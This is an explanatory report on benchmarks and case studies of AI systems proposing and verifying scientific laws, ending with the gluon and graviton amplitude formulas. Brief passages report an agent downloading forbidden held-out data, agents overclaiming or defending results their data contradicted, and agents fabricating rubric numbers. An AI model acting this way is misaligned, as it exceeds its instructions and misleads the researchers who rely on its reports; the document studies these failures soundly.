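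An LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, assigned the validity and structure scores. It agreed with the majority of five human experts on 92 per cent of rubric items. Its structure score matched the experts' exactly in only 67 per cent of cases, but was within one level in nearly all. The experts disagreed with one another about as much.

### How the models did

Huang and colleagues tested 14 models, giving each the same tools and up to 30 turns. The table shows average percentage scores for eight of them.

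| Model | Fit to real data | Validity | Structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 | 51.3 | 82.9 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 58.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 78.7 | 47.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 44.0 | 81.3 | 49.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1 | 80.9 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 37.2 | 72.5 | 42.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6 | 56.0 | 33.5 |

The reasoning models ran at medium effort, so the best of them might score better at a higher setting. The judge was also one of the models tested and ranked second to last on all three scores, so it does not seem to have favoured its own answers.

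GPT-6's average fit of 51 per cent means it was about level with the best published formulas overall. The average combines large wins, narrow losses and a few problems where the model submitted nothing usable and scored 0, so it is not the share of formulas that GPT-6 beat.

GPT-6 beat GPT-5.5 by 14.2 points at recovering hidden laws (95 per cent confidence interval 8.9 to 19.7), but its lead of 1.2 points on real data could easily be due to chance. One possible reason is that noise in real measurements limits how high any model can score. If noise causes most of the published formula's error, even the true law would score little more than 0.5.

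### Did the models already know the formulas?

Huang and colleagues tested whether models could recall the best published formula for a problem without seeing the data. They gave each model the names, units and typical ranges of the problem's variables and asked five times for the standard formula. A model counted as recalling the best published formula if at least three of its five answers had the right structure.

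All 14 models recalled the formula for 11 of the problems. These included the Beer–Lambert law for how much light a solution absorbs and the Gutenberg–Richter law for how often earthquakes of different sizes occur. Some but not all models recalled the formula for another 61 problems, and none did for the remaining 46. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, at 44 per cent. GPT-6 recalled 34 per cent, compared with 76 per cent of the formulas in the AI Feynman collection, so SciLaws-Bench depends much less on textbook knowledge than AI Feynman does.

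Models beat the published formula more often when they could not recall it. In the table, a win means a fit score above 0.52, and a tie means a score from 0.48 to 0.52.

| | 11 formulas that every model recalled | 46 formulas that no model recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wins on real data, average of all models | 12% | 36% |
| Wins on real data, GPT-6 | 36% | 59% |
| Ties on real data, average of all models | 49% | 16% |
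| Ties on real data, GPT-6 | 45% | 17% |
| Published form found in the simulator, average of all models | 92% | 61% |

A model that knows the standard formula often just submits it. For example, GPT-5.5 recalled the textbook formula on a problem about the strength of gravity at different latitudes, and tied. No model recalled the formula for the chiller problem, where GPT-5.5 fitted a new form and scored 0.81.

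This is good evidence that the wins do not come from reciting the best published formula. It is weaker evidence of discovery, partly because a formula may owe its fame to fitting well, which leaves little to improve. A model that fails a data-blind test may also still have learned a good formula. On one of the 46 problems, about how much carbon dioxide a porous material takes up as the pressure rises, GPT-5.5 tried several standard formulas by name and submitted the one that fitted best, the Tóth equation. Its fit score of 0.53 means its error was about 7 per cent lower than the reference's, but chemists have used the equation for decades.

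The simulator should be a stricter test, because the hidden law differs from the published one. GPT-6 recovered the complete hidden law in 42 per cent of problems, and in 39 per cent of those where no model had recalled the published formula. GPT-4o-mini never recovered it. The average over all models was 12 to 13 per cent, whether or not they could recall the published formula. On the Beer–Lambert problem, all 14 models found the published law, but none found the complete hidden law.

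Some of the hidden laws may be less new than they seem, however. In the crystal problem, the hidden law for the refractive index n at wavelength λ was

n² = A + B/(λ² − C) + Dλ²

GPT-5.5 recovered the hidden formula exactly after measuring 14 simulated crystals and trying one standard family of formulas after another. But the formula is a standard form in crystal optics, which physicists use for beta barium borate, a common laser crystal. It was new only compared with the formula the designers started from. The recall audit covered the published formulas but not the hidden ones, so part of GPT-6's 42 per cent may come from knowing which terms scientists usually add.

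### When a better fit is a worse law

Huang and colleagues also compared pairs of laws that different models had submitted for the same problem. The law with the better fit had the higher validity score in only 53.6 per cent of 9,279 comparisons, when a tie on validity counts as half. If fit and validity had nothing to do with each other, the figure would be 50 per cent. It rose to 66.4 per cent for pairs whose fit scores differed by at least 0.4. (Counting ties as half pulls the figure towards 50 per cent, so the two scores probably agreed more often than this when the validity scores differed.)

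The clearest example is a problem about how readily gold nuclei capture neutrons. At certain neutron energies, called resonances, capture becomes much more likely, which appears as a sharp peak in the data. Qwen3.7-Max submitted the best-fitting law of any model, with a fit score of 0.73, but its formula included a second resonance near 47 electronvolts that was not in the data. The formula satisfied two of the five rubric items and failed the check for cheating, so its validity score was 0.

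Laws with perfect validity scores could also fit the held-out data badly. In one particle physics problem, the agents had to find a formula for a ratio that describes how electric charge is spread inside the proton, as a function of a quantity called Q². They had 37 measurements with Q² up to 1.83, and the held-out data ran from 2.07 to 5.85. GPT-5.4-mini tried several formulas that fitted the 37 points about equally well, with a typical error of about 0.012, but their predictions at Q² = 5.85 ranged from 0.09 to 1.02. It chose one that behaved sensibly and scored 0.44 for fit, the third-best result. Eight of the 14 models got 0 for fit. Seven of those eight had perfect validity scores, because the rubric can rule out absurd laws but not wrong laws that behave sensibly.

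Fit on a given problem is a poor guide to structure, although models with higher average fit also had higher average structure scores, with a correlation of 0.83. Within GPT-6's results, the correlation between its fit on a problem and its structure score on the simulated version was only 0.06. GPT-5.5 scored just 0.21 for fit on the real crystal data, even though it recovered the whole hidden law for the simulated crystals.

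### Choosing which law to submit

Agents usually try several formulas before they submit one, and the one they submit is often not the best. Huang and colleagues reran the agents' saved code on the 66 problems that have a single group of data, and scored the intermediate formulas on the held-out data. GPT-5.4-mini's best formula in an attempt scored on average 14 points higher for fit than the one it submitted. The gap was only 3 to 4 points for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5.

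This accounts for much of the difference between the weaker and stronger models. GPT-5.4-mini averaged about 37 per cent on these problems. If it had always chosen the best formula it tried, it would have reached roughly 51 per cent, close to the 53 per cent that GPT-6 achieved with its actual choices. But always choosing the best formula requires the held-out data, which the agents did not have. In the proton problem, GPT-5.4-mini could hardly have determined from the 37 measurements which formula would do best at high Q². A model that tries more formulas is also more likely to find one that does well by luck.

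A second experiment tested whether a model could choose between finished answers. GPT-5.4-mini made 20 separate attempts at each of the 118 real-data problems. Using the training data but no scores, it picked the law it judged best from each group of five, then picked one of the four winners. Going from 5 attempts to 20 would have added 4.5 points for fit and 5.3 for validity with a perfect chooser, but added less than 2 points to either when GPT-5.4-mini chose.

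In 60 per cent of the groups of five, the model passed over a law that was at least as good as its choice on both fit and validity and better on at least one, so a trade-off between the two does not fully explain its choices. The model is small, though, and GPT-6 lost much less to poor choices within a single attempt, so GPT-6 might also choose better between attempts.

### How much a win is worth

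A model that beats the published formulas in SciLaws-Bench has found a law that predicts unseen observations better than the formulas specialists proposed for the same quantity. This is harder than fitting a table, and a model cannot do it just by repeating the best published formula.

But a model's formula can win with an error only 4 per cent below the reference formula's. The designers collected only about two and a half candidate laws per problem, so the literature may already contain a better one. Scientists may also have designed a formula for a wider range of conditions, or kept it short so that each constant has a physical meaning. On the record of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa, GPT-5.5 beat a reference formula with 12 constants by combining a cubic curve with three yearly cycles. This fits the record well, but the cubic curve is not based on emissions or on how the oceans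 absorb carbon dioxide, so there is little reason to trust its predictions decades ahead.

### Other tests on real data

An earlier test by Alfred and Sundararaghavan (2026), in *From Data to Theory*, relied much more on recall. They gave an agent published measurements of materials and told it to recall the governing equation, write it as code and fit it. With either GPT-4 or GPT-5, the agent succeeded on the Hall–Petch equation, which says that a metal is stronger when its crystal grains are smaller. The prompt named the equation, so this tested whether an agent can carry out an analysis. The agent had more trouble with Kuhn's equation, a less familiar law that relates the electronic properties of chain-like molecules to their length. It sometimes returned a wrong or incomplete formula that fitted almost as well as the right one.

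Agents have done better on scaling laws, which predict how well an AI model will perform from its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. These laws describe human-made systems, but the data are real records of training runs, and a good law can save a developer a lot of money. In *SLDBench v2*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight agents to predict the results of larger runs from smaller ones in 30 problems. When the agents had all the data on the smaller runs, their median R² was between 0.72 and 0.75, compared with 0.455 for a standard power law. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because the designers kept only problems on which the power law did badly.

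The agents did much worse when they had to buy each result at a price that reflected its computing cost. Their median R² fell to between 0.24 and 0.57. Most of them preferred cheap, small runs, which often cannot show how a law behaves at a large scale. In one problem, DeepSeek V4 Pro studied four cheap groups of models closely and took two early results from each of 14 others. It assumed without testing that performance improved with the same exponent in every group, and finished with an R² of −10.8. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest median, although it typically spent only 4 per cent of what all the data would have cost.

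An agent can also beat a published result without proposing any law. *NatureBench* (2026) has 90 tasks from papers in *Nature*'s sister journals, and an agent may use any method that predicts well. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, clearly surpassed the published result on 17.8 per cent of the tasks. Agents most often succeeded by turning the scientific problem into a familiar kind of machine-learning problem.

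*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether accurate predictions come with understanding. Its 26 problems come from current research in fields such as neuroscience and fusion. Most use scientific simulators, with some test data from the original studies. An agent submits a mechanism to explain puzzling observations. LLM judges then decide how many of the 306 insights that experts listed in advance follow from the mechanisms. In a problem about an Antarctic ice shelf, for example, a good mechanism should explain why ice deforms differently when squeezed and when stretched.

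| | Predictive accuracy | Insights | Problems with a violated scientific constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Human scientists' solutions | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

The agents predicted almost as well as the scientists but explained much less, and their mechanisms often contradicted basic assumptions of the field. The comparison favours the scientists, because many of the listed insights came from their own papers and agents got no credit for other valuable findings. But it also helped the agents that the judges could run the simulator themselves to work out what a mechanism implied. Without that help, Claude Fable 5.1's insight score fell from 42.4 to 22.7 per cent. A fusion researcher who reviewed its work on one reactor problem thought it was closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's.

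## How is a generalisation verified once it has been proposed?

Huang and colleagues found that agents on SciLaws-Bench often submitted a worse law than the best one they had tried. Finding a good law and showing that it is good are different tasks, and the effort required for the second depends on the kind of statement.

In mathematics, a proof can verify a generalisation for every case at once. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n². This is true for n = 1, and the next odd number after the first n is always 2n + 1. Since n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², if the claim holds for one n, it holds for the next. Checking individual cases is much weaker, because a pattern can hold for many cases and then fail. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. An AI model can still find a conjecture from a few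 cases, as happened with the gluon formula in the next section, and leave the proof until afterwards.

Scientists can't prove an empirical law the way mathematicians prove a theorem, because no set of axioms guarantees how air will behave tomorrow. They can only test the law's predictions. Even a failed prediction doesn't always refute the law, since the apparatus may be at fault, as when extra air got into Boyle's tube.

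| Proposal | Verification | What success establishes | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematical conjecture | Proof | The statement is true in every case, given the axioms | Finding the proof (checking it is usually much cheaper) |
| Empirical law | Tests on new observations | The law has survived so far, under the conditions tested | Instruments, materials and time |
| Law hidden in a simulator | Looking it up | The proposal matches the answer key | Almost nothing |

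Most of the benchmarks in this report check a proposed generalisation against a known answer, so they can score thousands of proposals with little effort. This method cannot verify a law that is new to science, because there is no known answer to compare it with.

### The problem of many candidates

Suppose a program proposes 1,000 false relations between the columns of a table, and an examiner tests each at the 5 per cent level. The examiner accepts a relation if chance alone would produce a result at least that strong no more than 5 per cent of the time. About 50 of the false relations will pass. If the program also proposes 10 true relations, and the test detects 80 per cent of true ones, the examiner will accept about 58 relations, of which about 50 are false.

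*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments (2026)* warns that agents can now produce publishable claims from data faster than scientists can verify them. This problem has three standard remedies.

One way to remove false relations is to test the survivors on fresh data. A second set of observations would cut the 50 false relations to two or three, and a third set would usually remove the rest. This works only if the program has not already used the fresh data, which can be hard to guarantee with an agent that has internet access. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that downloaded the held-out data for a protein problem despite instructions not to. The researchers had to restore an earlier version of the project and block the source.

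Another remedy is to correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by 1,000, so each relation has to pass at the 0.005 per cent level. The chance that even one false relation passes is then at most 5 per cent, but true relations are also less likely to pass. With a standard statistical test, an effect that the examiner would have detected 80 per cent of the time is now detected only about 10 per cent of the time, and restoring the 80 per cent takes about three times as much data. A less strict correction limits the share of false relations among those that pass.

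Researchers can preregister a study, which means registering their predictions and methods of analysis before they collect the data. Without preregistration, they can keep slicing and reanalysing the data until effects appear. Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell did this, and 18 of its papers were retracted (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*).

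Preregistration protects a test because researchers commit to an analysis before the data exist. But if a language model produces the data, for example by judging which of two food diaries contains fewer calories, a researcher can secretly try many prompts before registering one. Thomas and colleagues therefore suggest registering the analysis and then running it on the next suitable model to be released. They tried this on two problems with no real effect to find. When a prompt or setting produced a false effect with one model, the effect disappeared with the next model in about 73 per cent of cases and persisted in the rest. They also preregistered a smaller test of the proposal, in which six of seven false effects disappeared.

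### POPPER and e-values

Agents can also do some of the testing. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, introduced a system called POPPER, after the philosopher. It starts from a hypothesis in words, such as "gene A regulates the production of protein B", and a null hypothesis, which says that there is no such relation. It then repeats these steps:

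1. A design agent works out something that should be true if the null hypothesis is true, and plans a test of it. The agent sees the names and descriptions of the data tables but none of the values.
2. Another language model rejects the test if it is not relevant enough to the hypothesis.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis. It returns a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true.
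4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the earlier ones. It stops if the product is large enough or if it has used up its allowance of tests.

An e-value measures evidence against the null hypothesis. It is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payout from a £1 bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, nobody can expect to make money from such bets, even by reinvesting the winnings and choosing when to stop.

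Suppose three tests in a row give e-values of 4, 2.5 and 3, whose product is 30. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent, so 20 is the threshold for rejecting it at a 5 per cent error rate. In general, the threshold for an error rate of α is 1/α. Later tests may depend on earlier results, but under the null hypothesis each e-value must still average at most 1 given all earlier results.

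POPPER uses the conversion

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. With κ = ½, this is e = 1/(2√p). The table shows POPPER's tests of whether the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does ZAP70's protein bind to others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
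| Does ZAP70's activity vary with that of the pathway's genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Do variants that affect ZAP70's activity also affect the pathway? | None (the test failed to run) | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Do people with rare variants of ZAP70 differ in related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

(The separate e-values are calculated here with κ = ½ and reproduce the published total if the failed test counts as a p-value of 1.) The first test lowered the product, so an agent cannot improve its case by running tests at random. But the method is also cautious. At the 10 per cent error rate POPPER used, the threshold is 10, and a single test would need a p-value of 0.0025 to reach it.

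To measure the error rate, the researchers shuffled the columns of real data so that every relation in the data was false. To measure power, the share of true hypotheses that a method accepts, they used hypotheses from DiscoveryBench and genes that laboratory experiments had linked to two immune proteins.

| Method (target error rate 10%) | Error, DiscoveryBench | Power, DiscoveryBench | Error, interleukin-2 | Power, interleukin-2 | Error, interferon-gamma | Power, interferon-gamma |
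| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POPPER | 10.3% | 63.8% | 8.2% | 58.0% | 8.5% | 59.1% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 61.0% | 34.0% | 89.7% | 30.0% | 71.7% |
| Fisher's method of combining p-values | 31.1% | 74.1% | 26.4% | 80.0% | 17.3% | 65.0% |
| Ordinary agent | 7.8% | 38.3% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% | 2.0% |

POPPER kept its error rate close to the target and still accepted about six in ten true hypotheses. Nine specialists who did the interleukin-2 task had similar error rates and power, though the group was too small to show a modest difference. POPPER was almost ten times faster. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now a very old model, for these results. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error rate on interleukin-2 was 78 per cent. The mathematics guarantees the error rate only if the tests are relevant and the p-values are correct, and both depend on the language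 model.

The guarantee also applies to one hypothesis at a time, so an examiner who ran POPPER on 1,000 false hypotheses at this setting could still accept about 100 of them.

A more serious limitation is that shuffling removes every association from the data, including misleading ones. In real tissue, ZAP70 and the interleukin-2 genes might be active together only because both are active in immune cells. The second test in the example would then give a small p-value even if ZAP70 regulated nothing. POPPER's measured error rate does not include mistakes of this kind. The system also tries to refute the null hypothesis, whereas Karl Popper, whose name it takes, wanted scientists to try to refute their own theory.

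### Checking a formula against theory

A law in an established field can also be checked by seeing whether it follows from principles that scientists already have good reason to accept. If it does, the evidence for those principles also supports the law. Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2021) automated this check in *AI Descartes*. Their system, AI-Descartes, uses symbolic regression to find formulas that fit the data, then uses a theorem prover (a program that searches for logical proofs) to test whether each formula follows from a list of axioms.

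One of their examples is how much gas sticks to a surface, using Irving Langmuir's measurements of methane on mica. His theory says that the surface has S₀ sites, each of which can hold one molecule. At pressure p, gas lands at a rate of a × p × (number of empty sites) and leaves at a rate of b × (number of full sites). When the two rates are equal, the number of full sites, q, satisfies

a × p × (S₀ − q) = b × q

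and therefore

q = S₀Kp / (1 + Kp), where K = a/b

Symbolic regression proposed these two formulas, among others:

| Formula | Largest error on the data | Does it follow from the theory? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| q = (p² + 2p − 1) / (0.00888p² + 0.118p) | 4.9% | The prover ran out of time |
| q = p / (0.00927p + 0.0759) | 12.6% | Yes, with S₀ ≈ 108 and K ≈ 0.12 |

The first formula fits better, but below a pressure of about 0.41 it gives a negative amount of gas.

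The theory can be wrong too. For a different gas and surface, the formula that followed from these axioms was off by as much as 51 per cent. Another formula, equivalent to Langmuir's theory for a surface with two kinds of site, was never off by more than 10 per cent. The prover could not confirm that equivalence in time. AI-Descartes assumes that its axioms are correct and complete, so in a case like this it could favour the less accurate formula.

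AI-Descartes uses theory only after it has produced a list of formulas. *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues, 2023) combines the search for formulas with the use of theory. AI-Hilbert looks for a law that is close to both the data and what the axioms imply, and it returns a certificate that anyone can check by multiplying out brackets.

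Langmuir's law shows how such a certificate works. If S is the number of empty sites, the axioms can be written as S₀ − S − q = 0 and apS − bq = 0. Multiplying the first by ap and adding the second cancels S and gives Langmuir's law, ap(S₀ − q) − bq = 0. The multipliers, ap and 1, are the certificate. A reader can check them with one line of algebra, although finding such multipliers can be hard.

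AI-Hilbert can also use data to reject a wrong axiom. Cory-Wright and colleagues gave it five correct axioms about two orbiting bodies and a wrong formula for the orbital period, which ignored the mass of the smaller body. That formula works well for planets, which are much lighter than their stars. Using measurements of four pairs of stars, AI-Hilbert rejected the formula and derived Kepler's third law from the five correct axioms. In a separate test with noise-free data, it needed 71 observations to find the law with no axioms and 46 when only one axiom was missing.

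Both systems need people to write the relevant theory in a form that a computer can use. AI-Hilbert is limited to theories that can be written with polynomials, and it could not run on the largest problems it was tested on. Its axioms for Kepler's law included Newton's law of gravitation, which Kepler did not have. A derivation is most useful when the theory is already mature, and it can't confirm a law that contradicts the theory.

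### What laboratories still have to do

Statistical tests and derivations both assume the measurements are correct. If an instrument has a systematic error, held-out data from the same instrument will usually contain it too. In single-cell studies, for example, loose RNA from damaged cells can get into the measurements of healthy ones and make a gene seem active where it is not. As with Ptolemy's table, more data of the same kind would not help. Someone has to recalibrate the instrument, run a blank sample, or measure the quantity another way.

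An experiment is often needed to rule out confounding, in which a third factor produces the relation between two others. To find out whether ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, biologists can switch ZAP70 off in some cells, leave it on in otherwise identical ones, and compare how much interleukin-2 each group produces. Another laboratory can then repeat the experiment, in case the result depended on the first group's materials, equipment or habits. An AI agent can plan this work, and some can control laboratory robots, but the experiment still has to wait for the cells to grow.

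Verification must also establish the range of conditions in which a law holds. *Position* (Eulig, 2026) tested whether AI agents do this. The agents had to find a way to tell two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, apart by when their light reached a simulated detector in ice. In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two other models, the agent got a result that looked right but defended it with an explanation that its own data contradicted, or claimed that the result held more generally than the data showed.

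Three of the agents made the same mistake. They measured the share of light that arrived early in each event, with "early" defined relative to the event's total length. At 10 metres, the average share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, which the agents took to mean that electrons produced a sharper initial burst. The difference disappeared at 25 metres, where both averages were 0.51. Their explanation was also backwards, because in the first nanosecond at 10 metres the share was 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons.

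Eulig suggests repeating the measurement under slightly different conditions, which exposed the claims that were too general. Catching the other faulty claims required recalculating the right quantity, so the examiner had to know which quantity that was. The study is small and covers one problem, but repeating the measurement takes little effort and would suit almost any simulation.

### How well do AI systems check claims?

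The most direct evidence comes from *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on 203 tasks based on real biological data. Some data sets contained deliberate faults, and some analyses had traps. In one task, the agent had to find stretches of DNA that carry a chemical mark. The software looks for narrow peaks by default, but this mark covers broad regions, so the program runs normally but reports too little of the marked DNA.

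The models got perfect scores in 60.8 per cent of attempts at checking data and 34.2 per cent of attempts at checking analyses. However, they accepted sound data in only 19 of 64 cases, and a checker that rejects most good data is of limited use. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score, accepted one of its eight sound data sets, and Claude Opus 5 accepted five. The ranking is uncertain because there were so few cases per model.

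Models did not always adjust their conclusions after noticing a problem. Of the 425 attempts in which a model fully identified a fault in an analysis, 126 earned only half marks for how well the conclusions reflected the reliability of the result.

AI systems do much better when the task is to compare a report with a full record of the work. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from an agent's project and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. An auditor using GPT-5.6-Sol then looked for the false ones. Its F1 score, which is high only if it finds most of the false claims and raises few false alarms, was 0.965 out of 1 when it had the agent's complete, organised records. With the report alone, it scored 0.268, well below the 0.67 it would have scored by calling every claim false.

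This is closer to looking up an answer than to testing a law, because the correct figures were in the records. Queen and colleagues say that the score does not measure scientific correctness. An auditor could confirm that a report matches its data without noticing that the data are confounded.

Even simple fabrication can be hard to catch without the records. *Autonomous Research Agents (2026)*, a survey, points out that if an agent invents the number a rubric asks for, a judge who reads only the final report will give it full marks. Checking that the agent wrote code does not help, because the code may look plausible.

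People can also benefit from the records if they have help searching them. Queen and colleagues gave eight reviewers an hour to find errors planted in a research paper written by an AI system. The four who had only the paper and its code found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The four who could also question an AI auditor with access to the full records found an average of 3.5.

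## Has an AI system found a generalisation that was new to science?

At least one AI system has found a generalisation that was new to science. The best-documented case is a particle physics formula from February 2026. Physicists had worked out four cases, and from these GPT-5.2 Pro, a model that OpenAI sells to the public, proposed a formula for every case. A second OpenAI model then proved it. But people had chosen the problem and done much of the work before giving it to the model, and there is some disagreement about how much of the discovery was the model's.

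### The gluon formula

Gluons are the particles that carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. To find the probability that colliding gluons will produce a particular outcome, physicists calculate a quantity called a scattering amplitude. They usually begin with its simplest part, the tree-level amplitude, and add corrections later. Each gluon has a helicity, which is plus or minus depending on whether its spin points along its direction of travel or against it. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found a very short formula for the tree-level amplitude when exactly two gluons have minus helicity. When only one does, the textbook value of the amplitude is zero.

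Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, found a gap in the textbook argument. Each of the n gluons has a polarisation vector, and the argument chooses these vectors to be mutually perpendicular. The amplitude can then be non-zero only if every vector pairs with a momentum, but at most n − 2 momenta are available. This choice of vectors is impossible when the gluons' momenta line up in a way that the paper calls half-collinear.

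The alignment requires momenta that are complex numbers, or a spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space, so it has no counterpart in ordinary spacetime and no collider can test the result. Physicists often calculate in such settings. Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues (2026) point out in *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* that some three-particle amplitudes exist only in these settings, and that a standard method builds larger amplitudes from them.

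The physicists derived a step-by-step rule, or recursion, for the half-collinear amplitudes and used it to work out the cases with three to six gluons by hand. Apart from some standard factors, each answer is a combination of plus and minus signs, and the expressions soon became long. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro reduced them to short products, which hold when the minus gluon comes in and all the others go out.

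| Gluons | Terms in the physicists' expression | Factors in the simplified product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 6 | 32 | 4 |

GPT-5.2 Pro then proposed a formula for any number of gluons:

A = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻²) × the product, for m = 2 to n − 1, of (sg(m, m+1) + sg(1, 2…m))

Each sg is a sign, +1 or −1. The outgoing gluons are numbered from 2 to n, and each has a frequency ω and a number z for its direction. At every gap between neighbours in this list, two changes are compared. One is whether z rises or falls from one gluon to the next, and the other is whether the average z (weighted by ω) rises or falls from the gluons before the gap to those after it. If the two disagree at any gap, the amplitude is zero. Otherwise, it is +1 when z rises at an even number of gaps and −1 when z rises at an odd number.

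Here are three examples with four gluons, so three of them are outgoing. All three have the same frequency.

| z of the outgoing gluons | First gap | Second gap | Amplitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 2, 1 | z falls, average falls (3 to 1.5) | z falls, average falls (2.5 to 1) | +1 |
| 0, 3, 1 | z rises, average rises (0 to 2) | z falls, average falls (1.5 to 1) | −1 |
| 2, 3, 0 | z rises, average falls (2 to 1.5) | z falls, average falls (2.5 to 0) | 0 |

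An internal version of GPT-5.2 worked on the problem for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The recursion contains terms that are non-zero only if the two comparisons disagree at every gap in some run of outgoing gluons. Such disagreement would make the variance of the z values negative, so these terms are always zero. This leaves a single term, which is non-zero only if the comparisons agree at every gap. Writing that term out with signs gives the formula.

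The physicists then checked the formula by hand against the recursion. They also checked that it obeys several known constraints, such as Weinberg's soft theorem, a rule for what must happen as one gluon's energy goes to zero. According to Harvard's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?*, they spent a week on the checks and the write-up.

### How much was the model's own?

Andrew Strominger, one of the physicists, told Harvard that the group had stalled. Guevara had a very complicated expression that nobody could simplify, and an earlier version of ChatGPT had failed on it the previous spring. Strominger said the group might have "figured out a clever trick the next day" or might never have found one. His co-author Alex Lupsasca, who works at OpenAI, called the result the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI.

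Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) is more reserved. It traces the key insight, which was to look at the half-collinear case at all, to earlier work by Edward Witten and by Roiban, Spradlin and Volovich, and describes the model's part as recognising a pattern in complicated expressions. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so both companies have an interest in how people see the result, but they mostly agree on the facts. Anthropic accepts that the conjecture came from the model, and OpenAI accepts that people worked out the small cases.

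Krys, who wrote a doctoral thesis on amplitudes of this kind, gives a more independent opinion in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*. He credits people alone with finding the gap in the textbook argument, and probably the AI alone with the proof. He credits people and GPT-5.2 Pro together with the simplification, including the choice of the region where one gluon comes in and the rest go out. He put his own chance of finding the proof without strong help at under 5 per cent. OpenAI had not released the conversation behind the gluon formula, so Krys could not tell how much guidance the model had received, and outsiders cannot tell how many wrong formulas it proposed first.

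Krys also tested whether a model could have found the gap. He described the textbook argument to Claude Opus 4.6, without web search, and asked whether the argument had any exceptions. The model never considered special alignments of the momenta. It found the gap only when Krys told it that the argument failed in a specific regime and asked which one. The test was informal, with three or four tries per version of the question, but it supports the view that people contributed the harder idea.

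The model's step was still a full generalisation, since it went from four cases to infinitely many. Conditions were about as favourable as possible, because the data were exact and contained no irrelevant variables, and the recursion could be used to test any guess. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a physicist who was not an author, told OpenAI that finding simple formulas had always been "fiddly" and that he had long thought computers might automate it.

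### From gluons to gravitons

Three weeks later, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, in *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*. This time OpenAI (2026) published a transcript. It begins with an instruction to read and understand the gluon paper, followed by the paper's source text. Krys lists the later prompts, most of which are short. They include a request to generalise the paper to gravity, with two cautions about how gravity differs, and then replies such as "go ahead" and "yes please do that".

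The new formula applies when one graviton comes in and one of the outgoing gravitons has a z on the far side of the incoming one from all the rest. Apart from standard factors, the amplitude is a product of n − 2 numbers:

M = S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ₋₂, where Sₐ = ½ × the sum of |ωₐωⱼ(zₐ − zⱼ)| over all the other gravitons j

So the graviton amplitude depends on the sizes of the differences, while the gluon amplitude depends only on their signs. For five gravitons, the general expression has 44 terms when written out, and the formula replaces them with three factors. Guevara and colleagues derived the formula in two ways, from a symmetry of gravity (with some added assumptions) and from a recursion. Outside this region, they have only a sum whose number of terms grows exponentially.

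OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) says that GPT-5.2 Pro solved the problem with a "beautiful and surprising technique", the directed matrix-tree theorem. But Krys lists a prompt instructing the model to simplify its expression with the matrix-tree theorem. The list leaves out the model's answers, so the model may have brought up the theorem first. The paper itself says only that two OpenAI models "played a significant role at all stages". OpenAI says that most of the time between the two papers was spent on checking and writing up, not on finding the formula.

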